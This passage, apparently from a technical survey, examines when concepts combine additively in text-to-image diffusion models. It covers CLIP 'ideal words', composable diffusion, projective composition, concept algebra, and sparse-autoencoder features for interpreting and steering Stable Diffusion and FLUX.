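Suppose the claim is that "link" adds a solid span inside the decomposition of "bridge" but not on its own. A direct test could go like this:

1. Before generating anything, fix the question for the judge ("Is there a solid span between the two edges of the image?"), the seeds and the smallest effect worth reporting. With 200 seeds, the 95% interval is at most about ±0.10 for a difference between two shares and ±0.14 for an interaction, so 0.15 is a reasonable minimum.
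2. Generate images from nothing ("a photo of a" with no further word), from "link", from the rest and from the full sum, with the same 200 seeds each time and the same tokens throughout denoising.
3. Generate the images for the rest a second time without rescaling, so that the other elements keep the strength they have in the full sum.
4. Add five unrelated tokens to the rest, one at a time, each in place of "link" and with a vector of the same length. This shows how much any added token changes the share of spans.
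5. Have the judge score the images in random order without knowing which tokens produced them. Then calculate v(all) − v(rest) and the interaction, with intervals from resampling the seeds.

The test takes 2,000 images. The claim that "link" adds a span is wrong if the interval for v(all) − v(rest) lies entirely below 0.15, if the difference disappears without rescaling, or if the unrelated tokens add as many spans. The claim that the effect depends on the other elements is wrong if the interval for the interaction lies entirely between −0.15 and 0.15, because "link" would then have about the same effect on its own. If an interval includes 0.15, the result is inconclusive and the test needs more seeds.

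## When do concepts combine without changing each other?

The test for "link" requires 2,000 images and checks only one element of one decomposition. Testing every element of every list this way would be impractical, so it would help to know in advance when a word's contribution stays the same whatever accompanies it. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) notes that a word's meaning always depends on the surrounding text, but that language would be unusable if words did not also have some stable meaning to build on. Interpreting a decomposition one element at a time relies entirely on that stable meaning.

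### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues looked for this stable part in CLIP's embeddings of whole captions. They combined every option for one factor with every option for another, such as five colours with four objects, and asked whether the embedding of each caption is a sum:

u(green, house) = u₀ + u_green + u_house

Here u₀ is the average over all the captions, and u_green is the average over the "green" captions minus u₀. The paper calls vectors such as u_green "ideal words". u_green is what "green" adds on average across the objects, and it differs from CLIP's embedding of the word "green". If the sum is exact, changing "green" to "red" moves the embedding by the same amount for a house as for a bike.

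CLIP can be treated as a model in which the logarithm of the joint probability of a caption and an image is the inner product of their embeddings, plus a constant. Adding vectors then corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that the embeddings split exactly into sums of one vector per factor, such as object and colour, if and only if the factors are independent given any image. This means that someone who can already see the picture would learn nothing more about the colour from being told the object.

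Real embeddings meet this condition only roughly. For captions from MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, the average squared distance between a caption's embedding and its sum of ideal words was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between the embeddings of two captions. The variance of the embeddings is half of 0.78, or 0.39, so the ideal words seem to leave more than half of it unexplained. This estimate is uncertain, because the same calculation for one of the paper's other tests gives an error larger than the total variance, which is impossible.

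Classification results look better. Using 360 ideal-word vectors for single adjectives and objects instead of 28,175 vectors for the pairs, Trager and colleagues got both labels right for 11.5% of the MIT-States photographs, compared with 7.7% for the full captions. On a dataset of shoes, the ideal words did slightly worse than the full captions (10.8% compared with 12.4%). But classification is a lenient test, because even sums that approximate the full embeddings inaccurately give the same answer whenever the most likely object is the same for every adjective and the most likely adjective is the same for every object.

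Sums of ideal words fit less well for sets of captions that include idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "house" affects the meaning of "green" in "a photo of a green house", because the phrase can be read as "greenhouse". The sum of ideal words produced a house that was green in colour. Adding a setting as a third factor worked for "on the beach" and "on a street" but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano".

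### A photograph as a list of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use the same additive structure to explain images. Their method, SpLiCE, writes CLIP's embedding of an image as a positive weighted sum of about 5 to 20 entries from a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases. The result looks much like a Conceptor decomposition. They list four conditions that together guarantee that such a sum exists:

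1. Each image or text involves only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings contain these concepts and nothing else, such as the lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embeddings are linear in the concepts.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same embedding.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that these conditions hold exactly. They consider the third the most critical, and tested it by placing two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and comparing the embedding of the whole canvas with a weighted sum of the two images' separate embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, but the cosine between the sum and the whole-canvas embedding was only about 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained, even though this is an easy case because neither image changes how the other looks. For two captions joined together, the cosine was 0.88.

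Removing the words for glasses from the lists for photographs of faces lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while the accuracy for gender hardly changed (0.97 to 0.96). This is weak evidence that the elements act separately, because the classifier scores each label by an inner product with the reconstructed embedding, which makes the elements' contributions add up by construction, apart from a common scale. In Conceptor's weighted sum, the elements' contributions are not guaranteed to add up this way.

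### Adding noise predictions

One can avoid the text encoder's mixing by giving each concept its own run through the network and adding the results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derive a rule for this. Let x be an image and let c₁ and c₂ be two concepts. If the concepts are independent given the image, then

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x) p(c₁ | x) p(c₂ | x)

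By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x). Substituting this for both concepts gives

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₁) p(x | c₂) / p(x)

A diffusion model's noise prediction ε is, up to a negative factor, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image, called the score. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

ε(x | c₁, c₂) = ε(x) + [ε(x | c₁) − ε(x)] + [ε(x | c₂) − ε(x)]

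Each concept contributes an offset from the prediction without a prompt. In practice, Liu and colleagues multiply each offset by an adjustable weight. With a single concept, this rule becomes classifier-free guidance.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, by asking for objects at given positions. The model succeeded in 86.4% of images with one requested position, 59.2% with two and 31.4% with three. If each position succeeded or failed independently, the last two figures would be about 75% and 65%, so the concepts do interfere with each other. With text prompts, combining a bird with a flower gave an object with the bird's shape and the flower's colour, and combining a dog with a sofa gave a sofa shape with dog fur. Liu and colleagues note that such failures usually occur when both objects belong in the centre of the image.

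### Why the rule is inexact during denoising

Concepts that are independent given a finished image may not be independent given a noisy one. A clear photograph shows whether there is snow and whether someone is wearing a coat. In a very noisy version, both are uncertain, and evidence for snow also makes a coat more likely. The offsets then no longer add up to the correct prediction.

Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, describe the same problem in terms of distributions. The sampler needs the score of the combined distribution after noise is added, but adding scores combines distributions that already include noise. Suppose x is a single number whose distribution without a prompt has mean 0 and variance 1, and each of two concepts narrows the variance to 1/2. Liu and colleagues' rule combines them into a distribution with variance 1/3. Adding noise with variance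 1 should raise this to 4/3, about 1.33. Applying the rule after adding the noise to each distribution gives 1.2 instead. The error disappears when there is no noise and when there is so much that all the distributions become the same.

Du and colleagues blame the sampler, not the model. To correct for this, they take several small random steps at each noise level, so that the sample settles into the distribution defined by the summed scores before the noise is reduced. At the last level, that distribution is the intended one.

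### Two shifts, one or two coordinates

A correct sampler is not enough if the concepts overlap. Suppose that an image has two coordinates, and that without a prompt these follow a normal distribution with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each direction, written N(0, I). One concept shifts the mean to (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1). In general, for shifts a and b,

N(a, I) · N(b, I) / N(0, I) ∝ N(a + b, I)

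The combined mean is (1, 1), so the image has both properties to the right degree. If both concepts instead shift the first coordinate by 1, the combined mean is (2, 0), which matches neither concept.

The sum of the offsets is correct at every noise level in both cases, so the sampler isn't the source of the problem. Neither concept's offset depends on the other. The problem is that the rule specifies the wrong result when two concepts act on the same property. Suppose an image counts as showing the first concept if its first coordinate is between 0.5 and 1.5. This is true of 24% of images without a prompt, 38% with either concept and 24% with both. The concepts interact strongly by this measure, because the second completely cancels the effect of the first even though neither offset has changed. Measuring only the mean would show no interaction.

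### Separate parts and a suitable background

Whether concepts combine without changing each other depends on whether they change different parts of the image. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on this idea. For each concept, we choose which aspect of its images to keep, such as the style or a region. The combination is a successful "projective composition" if each of these aspects has the same distribution as it does under that concept alone.

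Their sufficient condition replaces p(x) in Liu and colleagues' rule with a background distribution. Each concept must have its own set of coordinates, with no overlap between sets. Under each concept, the coordinates outside its set must keep their background distribution and be independent of those inside it. The sets must also be independent of one another in the background. If these conditions hold, adding the offsets gives a projective composition, and an ordinary sampler produces it because noise affects each coordinate separately.

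Whether concepts combine correctly can depend on the choice of background. Bradley and colleagues trained models on CLEVR scenes and combined up to nine positions, each learned from images with a single object. With an empty scene as the background, this worked for several objects but deteriorated as more were added. When the background was the distribution of all single-object images, the combination failed, and often no objects appeared. In a simplified version with n positions, the most likely result had a strength of 1/n at each position instead of 1. A third model, trained on scenes with one to five objects, could generate more than five even with its ordinary unconditional distribution as the background, though with some artefacts. In cluttered scenes, adding an object at one position changes little elsewhere. Bradley and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why the rule often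 works for text-to-image models, whose training images contain many different things.

It can also be hard to guess from their names whether two concepts overlap. Yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Yellow differs from CLEVR's grey background mainly in the blue channel, and it combined with the colours whose blue-channel values are roughly the same as the background's.

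Properties such as "oil painting" don't correspond to particular pixels, so Bradley and colleagues extend the theorem to hidden features. If some smooth, invertible transformation turns the image into features that meet the condition, the combined distribution is correct, even if nobody knows the transformation. But they can guarantee that ordinary sampling works only if the transformation preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does. According to the extended theorem, a correct combination should exist for every pair of colours, yet both the ordinary sampler and more sophisticated ones failed to produce it for the difficult pairs.

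### Deer, humans and antlers

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar condition, called causal separability. Two concepts meet it if the part of the image that depends on each concept can be generated without knowing the other, and the parts can then be put together. This must hold at every noise level. When it does, the concepts' scores add, apart from a shared baseline. Species and sex don't meet the condition, because male deer have antlers and men do not, and no part of the image shows sex in the same way for both species. The paper's method failed on this example.

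The method, concept algebra, replaces only the part of the score that belongs to one concept:

s_edit = (I − P) s_prompt + P s_style

The matrix P keeps only the directions in which the score changes when the style changes. Comparing prompts such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style" identifies these directions. Ten people ranked the results for 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They preferred concept algebra 47.6% of the time, simple addition of scores 16.4% and an ordinary prompt 16.2%, and judged all three bad 19.8% of the time. Concept algebra's advantage over simple addition suggests that the full offset for a style also changes the subject, perhaps because Baroque paintings usually show people rather than power plants.

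Wang and colleagues also replaced the sex-related part of a prompt's score with the average for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". This produced androgynous people rather than a mixture of men and women, so a weighted sum can't always be read as a list of alternatives.

### Which combinations qualify?

No study has tested these conditions across ordinary prompts. The table combines the available examples with some inferences from the theory.

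| Combination | Likely to combine cleanly? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in separate places | Mostly, if there are few | CLEVR tests by Liu and colleagues and Bradley and colleagues |
| Object and background, such as a horse and a field of yellow flowers | Often | One successful example, and inference |
| Subject and artistic style | Often | Examples, though the ratings of unlikely pairs favoured concept algebra over plain addition |
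| Animal and accessory, such as a dog and a red hat | Perhaps | One example |
| Two animals in the same place | No | "Dog" with "horse" gave unexpected results |
| Sex and species | No | The example of deer and humans |
| Two words for the same property | No, the effect overshoots | Inference from the Gaussian example |
| Texture and shape of one object, from two nouns | Probably not | Inference |

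Location in the image explains many of the rows. *Divide-and-Denoise* (Gupta, Barabanshchikova and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem. If one model draws a dog in the centre and another draws a cat there, multiplying their distributions typically gives incoherent, overlapping animals. The paper's method assigns each model its own region of the image at every denoising step, and it reduced missing objects and mismatched attributes.

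Texture and shape are a less clear case. They occupy the same pixels, but so do style and subject, which often combine well, and a model could have separate features for texture and shape. However, a noun usually implies both a texture and a shape, and only some of its properties may appear in the picture, as with "gecko" and "hose" in the snake. The same thing happened with Liu and colleagues' furry sofa, even though the concepts had separate runs through the network. The dog concept contributed only fur, although on its own it would have produced a whole dog.

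Many of Conceptor's lists contain closely related elements, such as the names in the list for "president", which probably violate the condition of separate parts. Conceptor also forms its sums before the text encoder, a case neither theorem covers. Even with separate runs, a word's offset depends on the noisy image, which the other words have helped to form. The Gaussian example avoids this only because its offsets are the same everywhere.

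Bradley and colleagues show that when their basic condition holds, the offsets of different concepts are at right angles at every noisy image. One could therefore look for violations by computing the offsets for "gecko" and "hose" at many noise levels and measuring the angle between them. An angle clearly different from 90 degrees would show that the words do not meet the condition, but a right angle would not prove that they do, because the condition also requires the separate parts to be independent in the background.

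## Do phrases or features inside the network give more stable explanations?

Each element of a Conceptor explanation has to be a single token, and its effect depends on the other tokens it appears with. Explanations can be more stable if they instead use larger units, such as phrases, or features that a second network finds in the image model's activations. Neither approach removes the dependence on context.

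### Phrases averaged over many texts

In *Concept Lancet*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 5,078 visual concepts, including phrases such as "wearing sunglasses" and "made of wood". They used a language model to write about 30 short texts for each concept, such as "A flickering candle casts dancing shadows on the walls" for "candle". They then encoded the texts and used the average encoding as the concept's vector. Averaging should preserve what the texts have in common and mostly cancel out incidental details such as the shadows and walls.

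The purpose of the method is to edit images. To turn a cat into a dog, an editor moves the image's representation from "cat" towards "dog", and has to decide how far. A vision-language model first looks at the image and its caption and lists the relevant concepts, usually a few dozen. The method then finds the coefficients w that minimise

|v − Dw|² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

Here v is the representation to be edited, either the encoded caption or the noise prediction. The columns of D are the vectors of the listed concepts, and the second term pushes small coefficients to zero. The concepts never account for v completely, which leaves a remainder r = v − Dw. To make the edit, the method replaces the vector for "cat" with the one for "dog", keeps the coefficient, and adds r back.

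On a standard set of image edits, this preserved the rest of the picture better than a preset strength did. With one editor, P2P-Zero, the visual difference between the edited image and the original (LPIPS) fell from 0.274 to 0.120. The edits matched the target concept only slightly better, with CLIP similarity rising from 20.8 to 21.1.

A phrase such as "made of wood" is clear on its own. Luo and colleagues added three concepts to every image in the set, and their results can show whether a concept's vector has the same effect in different pictures. Adding "dog" raised the images' CLIP similarity to the word by 5.1 to 5.8 points across four types of image, and "wearing hat" raised it by 1.9 to 2.3. "Watercolor" varied more, from 2.9 points for artificial images to 5.9 for natural ones, perhaps because some of the artificial images already looked painted. These are averages, and single images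 can need quite different strengths. The method's coefficient for turning an apple green was 0.586, and for a rose it was 0.695. At 0.9, a brown patch appeared on the apple, and at 1.5 the apple became a corrupted object.

A list of phrases can miss hidden associations in the model that Conceptor's list of tokens can reveal. The vision-language model chooses the concepts from the picture, so it would probably never list an association such as the one between "journalist" and "jews". The remainder, which goes into every edited image, is also unreadable. The coefficients depend on which other concepts are on the list, as ConceptAttention's scores do. In the supplement to *Concept Lancet*, Luo and colleagues report that the method has difficulty moving objects or changing their number. A list of phrases has no obvious way to represent position or number.

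### Refining the weighted sum

*CusConcept* (Xu, Hao and Han, 2024) starts with a weighted sum of tokens much like Conceptor's, but uses it to explain one aspect of a single image at a time. The user names an aspect, such as age, and GPT-4 supplies about 22 words for it. The object gets its own list of 500 nouns. A small network weights the words to produce one pseudo-token for the age and another for the object. As in Conceptor, learning the weights directly did not work, and the resulting images had almost nothing in common with the original.

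In a second stage, Xu and colleagues start from these sums and optimise the two vectors without requiring them to remain sums of words. On 56 photographs, this raised the similarity between generated and original images from 0.662 to 0.701. The share of photographs for which the closest attribute word was correct fell from 0.446 to 0.411, a difference of only two photographs. For objects, the closest word was correct for one more photograph than before.

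These figures are weak evidence that the vectors drifted from their meanings. The clearer loss is that, after the refinement, no one can rebuild the vector from the words and their weights, because the list describes only where the optimisation began and not what it added. The optimisation can also go wrong. In a comparison run that started from the word "pole", the optimised vectors produced a human face, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the word's other meaning, a Polish person.

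The attribute vectors produced no meaningful image on their own, but worked when combined with an object. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors contain no information about the object. It also means that testing an attribute vector alone would show almost nothing about its effect in a prompt.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of words. Let h be the activation vector at one position in some layer of the model, such as one image patch. In a common design, the autoencoder computes

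s = TopK(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + Σ_j s_j f_j

W, b and c are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each f_j is a learned vector, called a feature, and s_j is its strength at this position. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Other versions limit the number of active features by penalizing the sum of their strengths, as *CASL* (2026) does for the innermost layer of a U-Net.

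This is again a weighted sum, but the autoencoder learns its features once, from many prompts, and then computes their strengths for any new activation in a single step. The features also don't come with names.

What the features can describe depends on the layer they come from. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, where each vector corresponds to a token in context. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, worked inside the U-Net of SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They chose the four blocks whose removal changed the images most, out of the 11 blocks that receive the text. They recorded what each chosen block added to its input for 1.5 million prompts, which gave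 384 million vectors per block, and trained a separate autoencoder with 5,120 features for each block.

Features in one of the four blocks mostly affect composition, those in another local details, and those in a third colour, texture and style. The fourth block's role was harder to determine.

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) learned features from the vectors of image patches about halfway through the transformer FLUX.1. At first, more than 99% of the features never became active, because a few directions contained most of the variation in the vectors. Rescaling the directions to equal variance reduced the share of inactive features to under 30%.

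Researchers can also use an autoencoder outside the image model. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) applied one to features that a separate vision model extracted from real and generated images. They found that some image models draw too few bird feeders and too many palm trees. This finding describes the models' output but does not show which internal computation is responsible.

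### Naming the features and testing the names

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images in which it is most active. Shabalin and colleagues automated this with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave it images with the active areas marked in blue, and it described what the images had in common. In a separate step, it judged whether further images fitted the description. By this test, features were generally easier to interpret than the network's own neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

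Olson and colleagues labeled features by their effects instead. They strengthened one feature at a time in the encoded prompt, generated four images, and asked a vision-language model for keywords that distinguished these from the originals. The labels included "neon", "elderly" and "blonde hair". These labels describe what happens when a feature is strengthened, while labels based on activation describe when it is active.

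Steering means turning a feature up, in the simplest case by replacing h with h + a f_j at chosen positions, where a sets the strength. Surkov and colleagues tested steering on 296 pairs of prompts, such as one for a pig and one for a bunny. They generated both images from the same noise and transferred the most distinctive features of one into the other. For the same amount of change to the image, this came closer to the desired result than transferring individual neurons in every category of edit except deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. Transferring the whole activation was also highly effective. Features therefore mainly offer finer control, which is useful but doesn't show that they are the units the model itself uses.

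The test by Olson and colleagues gives weaker support. They checked 100 combinations of a prompt and a feature with CLIP:

| Image | Text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Prompt plus the feature's label | 0.228 |

The steered images matched the prompt better once it included the label. But steering had lowered the score by 0.048, and adding the label recovered only 0.012 of that, so steering evidently changed much more than the named attribute. Adding a word might also raise the score by itself, so it would help to score the original images against the prompt with the label. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, steering was substantially harder and many features had no clear meaning.

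### Does a feature do the same thing everywhere?

The gradient argument about tokens applies to features too. The vector f_j is fixed, but the effect of adding it depends on everything else in the activation. Lei and Yao (2026) likewise point out in *SharedSAE* that a feature's direction affects the denoising only after the rest of the U-Net has transformed it.

Experiments show this dependence most clearly when the prompt changes. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that a feature for anime style worked on the prompt "A cartoon" but not on "A person". They suggest that a feature may work only on images that are already related to it. This is the same kind of interaction as between "link" and the rest of "bridge".

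Surkov and colleagues also tried features on an empty prompt, which comes close to measuring a solo effect. Composition features often produced related objects. Style features turned the whole picture into a texture, although in a normal prompt they could change only a small area. Features for local details produced abstract images that were hard to connect with their effects elsewhere. Surkov and colleagues think these features need suitable features in other blocks to have their usual effect.

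The right place to intervene can vary too. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used learned edits, rather than autoencoder features, to add spectacles to SDXL Turbo's images. They trained one edit for each part of the U-Net. The edit worked in the early blocks for "A photo of Simba", but worked best in the late blocks for "A photo of Jack Sparrow". Two prompts are not much evidence, but they suggest that a concept may not have one fixed location.

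Features carry over fairly well between denoising steps. Those that Surkov and colleagues learned from single-step images also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step process and in ordinary Stable Diffusion XL with about 25 steps. After the first few steps, the set of active features changed little from one step to the next, though style features began to take effect later than composition features.

Lei and Yao measured a different kind of stability. They trained one autoencoder with 10,240 features for the same four blocks and all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion XL. For each of eight concepts, they identified the ten features that best distinguished prompts with the concept from prompts without it. They then changed the conditions and calculated what fraction of the features in either the old or new set appeared in both.

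| What changed | One shared autoencoder | Separate autoencoders for SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | 0.811 | 0.803 |
| The seed | 0.525 | 0.737 |
| The range of denoising steps | 0.735 | not applicable |

For sets of ten, 0.811 means that about nine features stayed the same with new prompts, and 0.525 means that about seven did with a new seed in the shared autoencoder. These figures only measure which features accompany a concept, so a feature could appear in every set and still have a different effect in each prompt.

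Lei and Yao also found that activity related to a concept moves from an early block to later ones as the image forms, and that different features take over along the way. Whether a concept appears as one lasting feature or a succession of them depends partly on how the autoencoder is trained. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in the denoising process. Much of each activation was predictable from the one before, so they trained an autoencoder on the first activation and on the part of each later activation that a linear prediction missed.

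With this method, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their effect on the activations in a single transition between two points, compared with 4% when the autoencoder was trained on the plain activations. Some of the gap arises because the measure uses the same linear predictions as the method. When the measure used simple differences between neighbouring points instead, the figures were 59% and 37%.

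Yeung and colleagues then switched the prompt at one of four known points, for example from a cat to a tiger. The five features that changed most identified the right point in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for the plain version, which is no better than guessing. A user can tell from such features when something entered the picture. But the five features did not identify the kind of edit, and the researchers leave open what the features mean and what they cause.

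### Splitting, absorption and rival dictionaries

A feature's label can also mislead because of how the autoencoder divides up concepts. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for birds. A larger one can reduce its error through feature splitting, in which it learns separate features for finches, gulls and penguins and may lose the general one. Neither version is wrong, but they give different accounts of the same activations, much as Conceptor's two lists for "bird" did.

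Absorption is harder to notice. Let b be the direction for birds in general and p the direction for what is special about penguins. The autoencoder can represent a penguin with two active features, b and p, or with one feature that points along b + p. Because it has to use few features, it tends to use the single one. The bird feature then activates for finches and gulls but not for penguins. The images that activate it most would all show birds, so the label "bird" would look right, but switching the feature off would not change the penguins.

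*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) cites both problems, along with the finding that large autoencoders often give unstable decompositions, with no standard set of features across runs or sizes. The reason is similar to the one for Conceptor. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features, and many dictionaries of features can achieve this about equally well. Most research on these problems concerns language models, so their severity in image models is uncertain.

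There is some evidence from image models, though. Besides the autoencoder, Shabalin and colleagues tested a method that builds its dictionary from actual activations in the training data. The two dictionaries scored about the same in the automatic interpretability test, but the autoencoder's features mostly stood for concrete things, such as hats and faces, while the other method's mostly stood for colours, textures and regions. Yeung and colleagues compared two autoencoders that used the same images and had the same number of features. The autoencoders differed only in which reconstruction errors counted most, but this changed when most of their features acted.

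### Features designed to combine

Choosing the concepts in advance is one way to avoid an arbitrary dictionary. El Harzli and colleagues listed attributes such as "blond hair", "standing" and "holding a gun", and wrote about 1,500 prompts that combine them. Each concept gets its own block of ten numbers, which are the same in every prompt that contains the concept and zero in all others. Training finds these numbers and a matrix that turns them into Stable Diffusion 3.5's encoded prompts.

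Since a concept's numbers never change, its contribution to the encoded prompt is always the same vector. The model is therefore

x ≈ Σ_k u_k

where x is the encoded prompt, the sum runs over the concepts in it, and u_k is the fixed vector for concept k. This is close to the "ideal words" of Trager and colleagues. It also means that larger blocks, which El Harzli and colleagues propose as a way to separate concepts more finely, would not make new contributions possible. A hundred fixed numbers still yield a single fixed vector.

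The training prompts left out certain combinations, such as blond hair with blue eyes in particular settings. El Harzli and colleagues then replaced the vector for brown hair with the one for blond hair in these settings. The hair changed colour in all of the more than 50 images they looked at. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. The method makes the contributions stable in the encoded prompt, but the image model can still respond to the same vector differently in each prompt. The method also can't discover a concept that isn't on the list.

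### Useful without being unique

A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that a feature can be useful without being unique. If adding a certain vector reliably gives an animal tiger stripes, an artist can use that vector even if another training run would not have found it. Researchers can test for this effect without deciding which dictionary of features is correct.

Yeung and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared steering across several autoencoder designs whose features behave quite differently over time. For the same amount of distortion, most differences between the designs were within the margin of error. Lei and Yao also removed unwanted content by suppressing ten features in each block. On 142 prompts, the number of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 59 to 1. Because they suppressed the features together, the result doesn't show what any one of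 them contributed.

If very different dictionaries steer equally well, successful steering cannot show which of them matches how the model itself represents things. Steering can therefore support a claim such as "adding this feature makes the style more like anime in prompts for cartoons", but not the claim that the model builds its cartoons from this feature. Evidence for the second claim should at least show that the feature reappears in other training runs and in dictionaries of other sizes.

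### The options side by side

The table includes the methods from earlier sections. "Interactions" refers to whether the explanation itself shows that one unit changes another's effect.

| Method | Unit explained | Who supplies the vocabulary | Interactions visible? | How the claim is tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps (DAAM) | Word in the prompt | Author of the prompt | No | Comparison with object outlines | One image |
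| ConceptAttention | Named concept | User | No | Comparison with object outlines | One image |
| B-cos model | Token in the prompt | Author of the prompt | No | Reconstruction, replacing words | Training a new image model |
| Removal test | Word in the prompt | Author of the prompt | Only if words are also removed together | New images without the word | One set of images per word |
| Shapley values with interactions | Word or token | Author of the prompt | Yes, as averages over contexts | New images from many subsets | Hundreds of subsets or more |
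| Conceptor | Single token in a sum | CLIP's tokenizer | No | Reconstruction, changing coefficients | 100 images and up to 500 training steps per concept |
| Concept Lancet | Word or phrase | Language and vision-language models | No | Quality of edits | About 153,000 texts once, then under 0.2 seconds per decomposition |
| CusConcept | Optimised vector | User names aspects, GPT-4 lists words | No | Reconstruction, word retrieval | About 3.5 minutes per image |
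| Sparse autoencoder | Learned feature | Training, with labels added later | No | Steering | Activations from 10,000 to 1.5 million prompts, once |
| Supervised features | Chosen concept | Researchers | No, the model is a plain sum | New combinations | 1,500 prompts and 12 minutes of training |

The costs are those of producing an explanation. Checking one claimed effect costs about the same for a token, a phrase or a feature.
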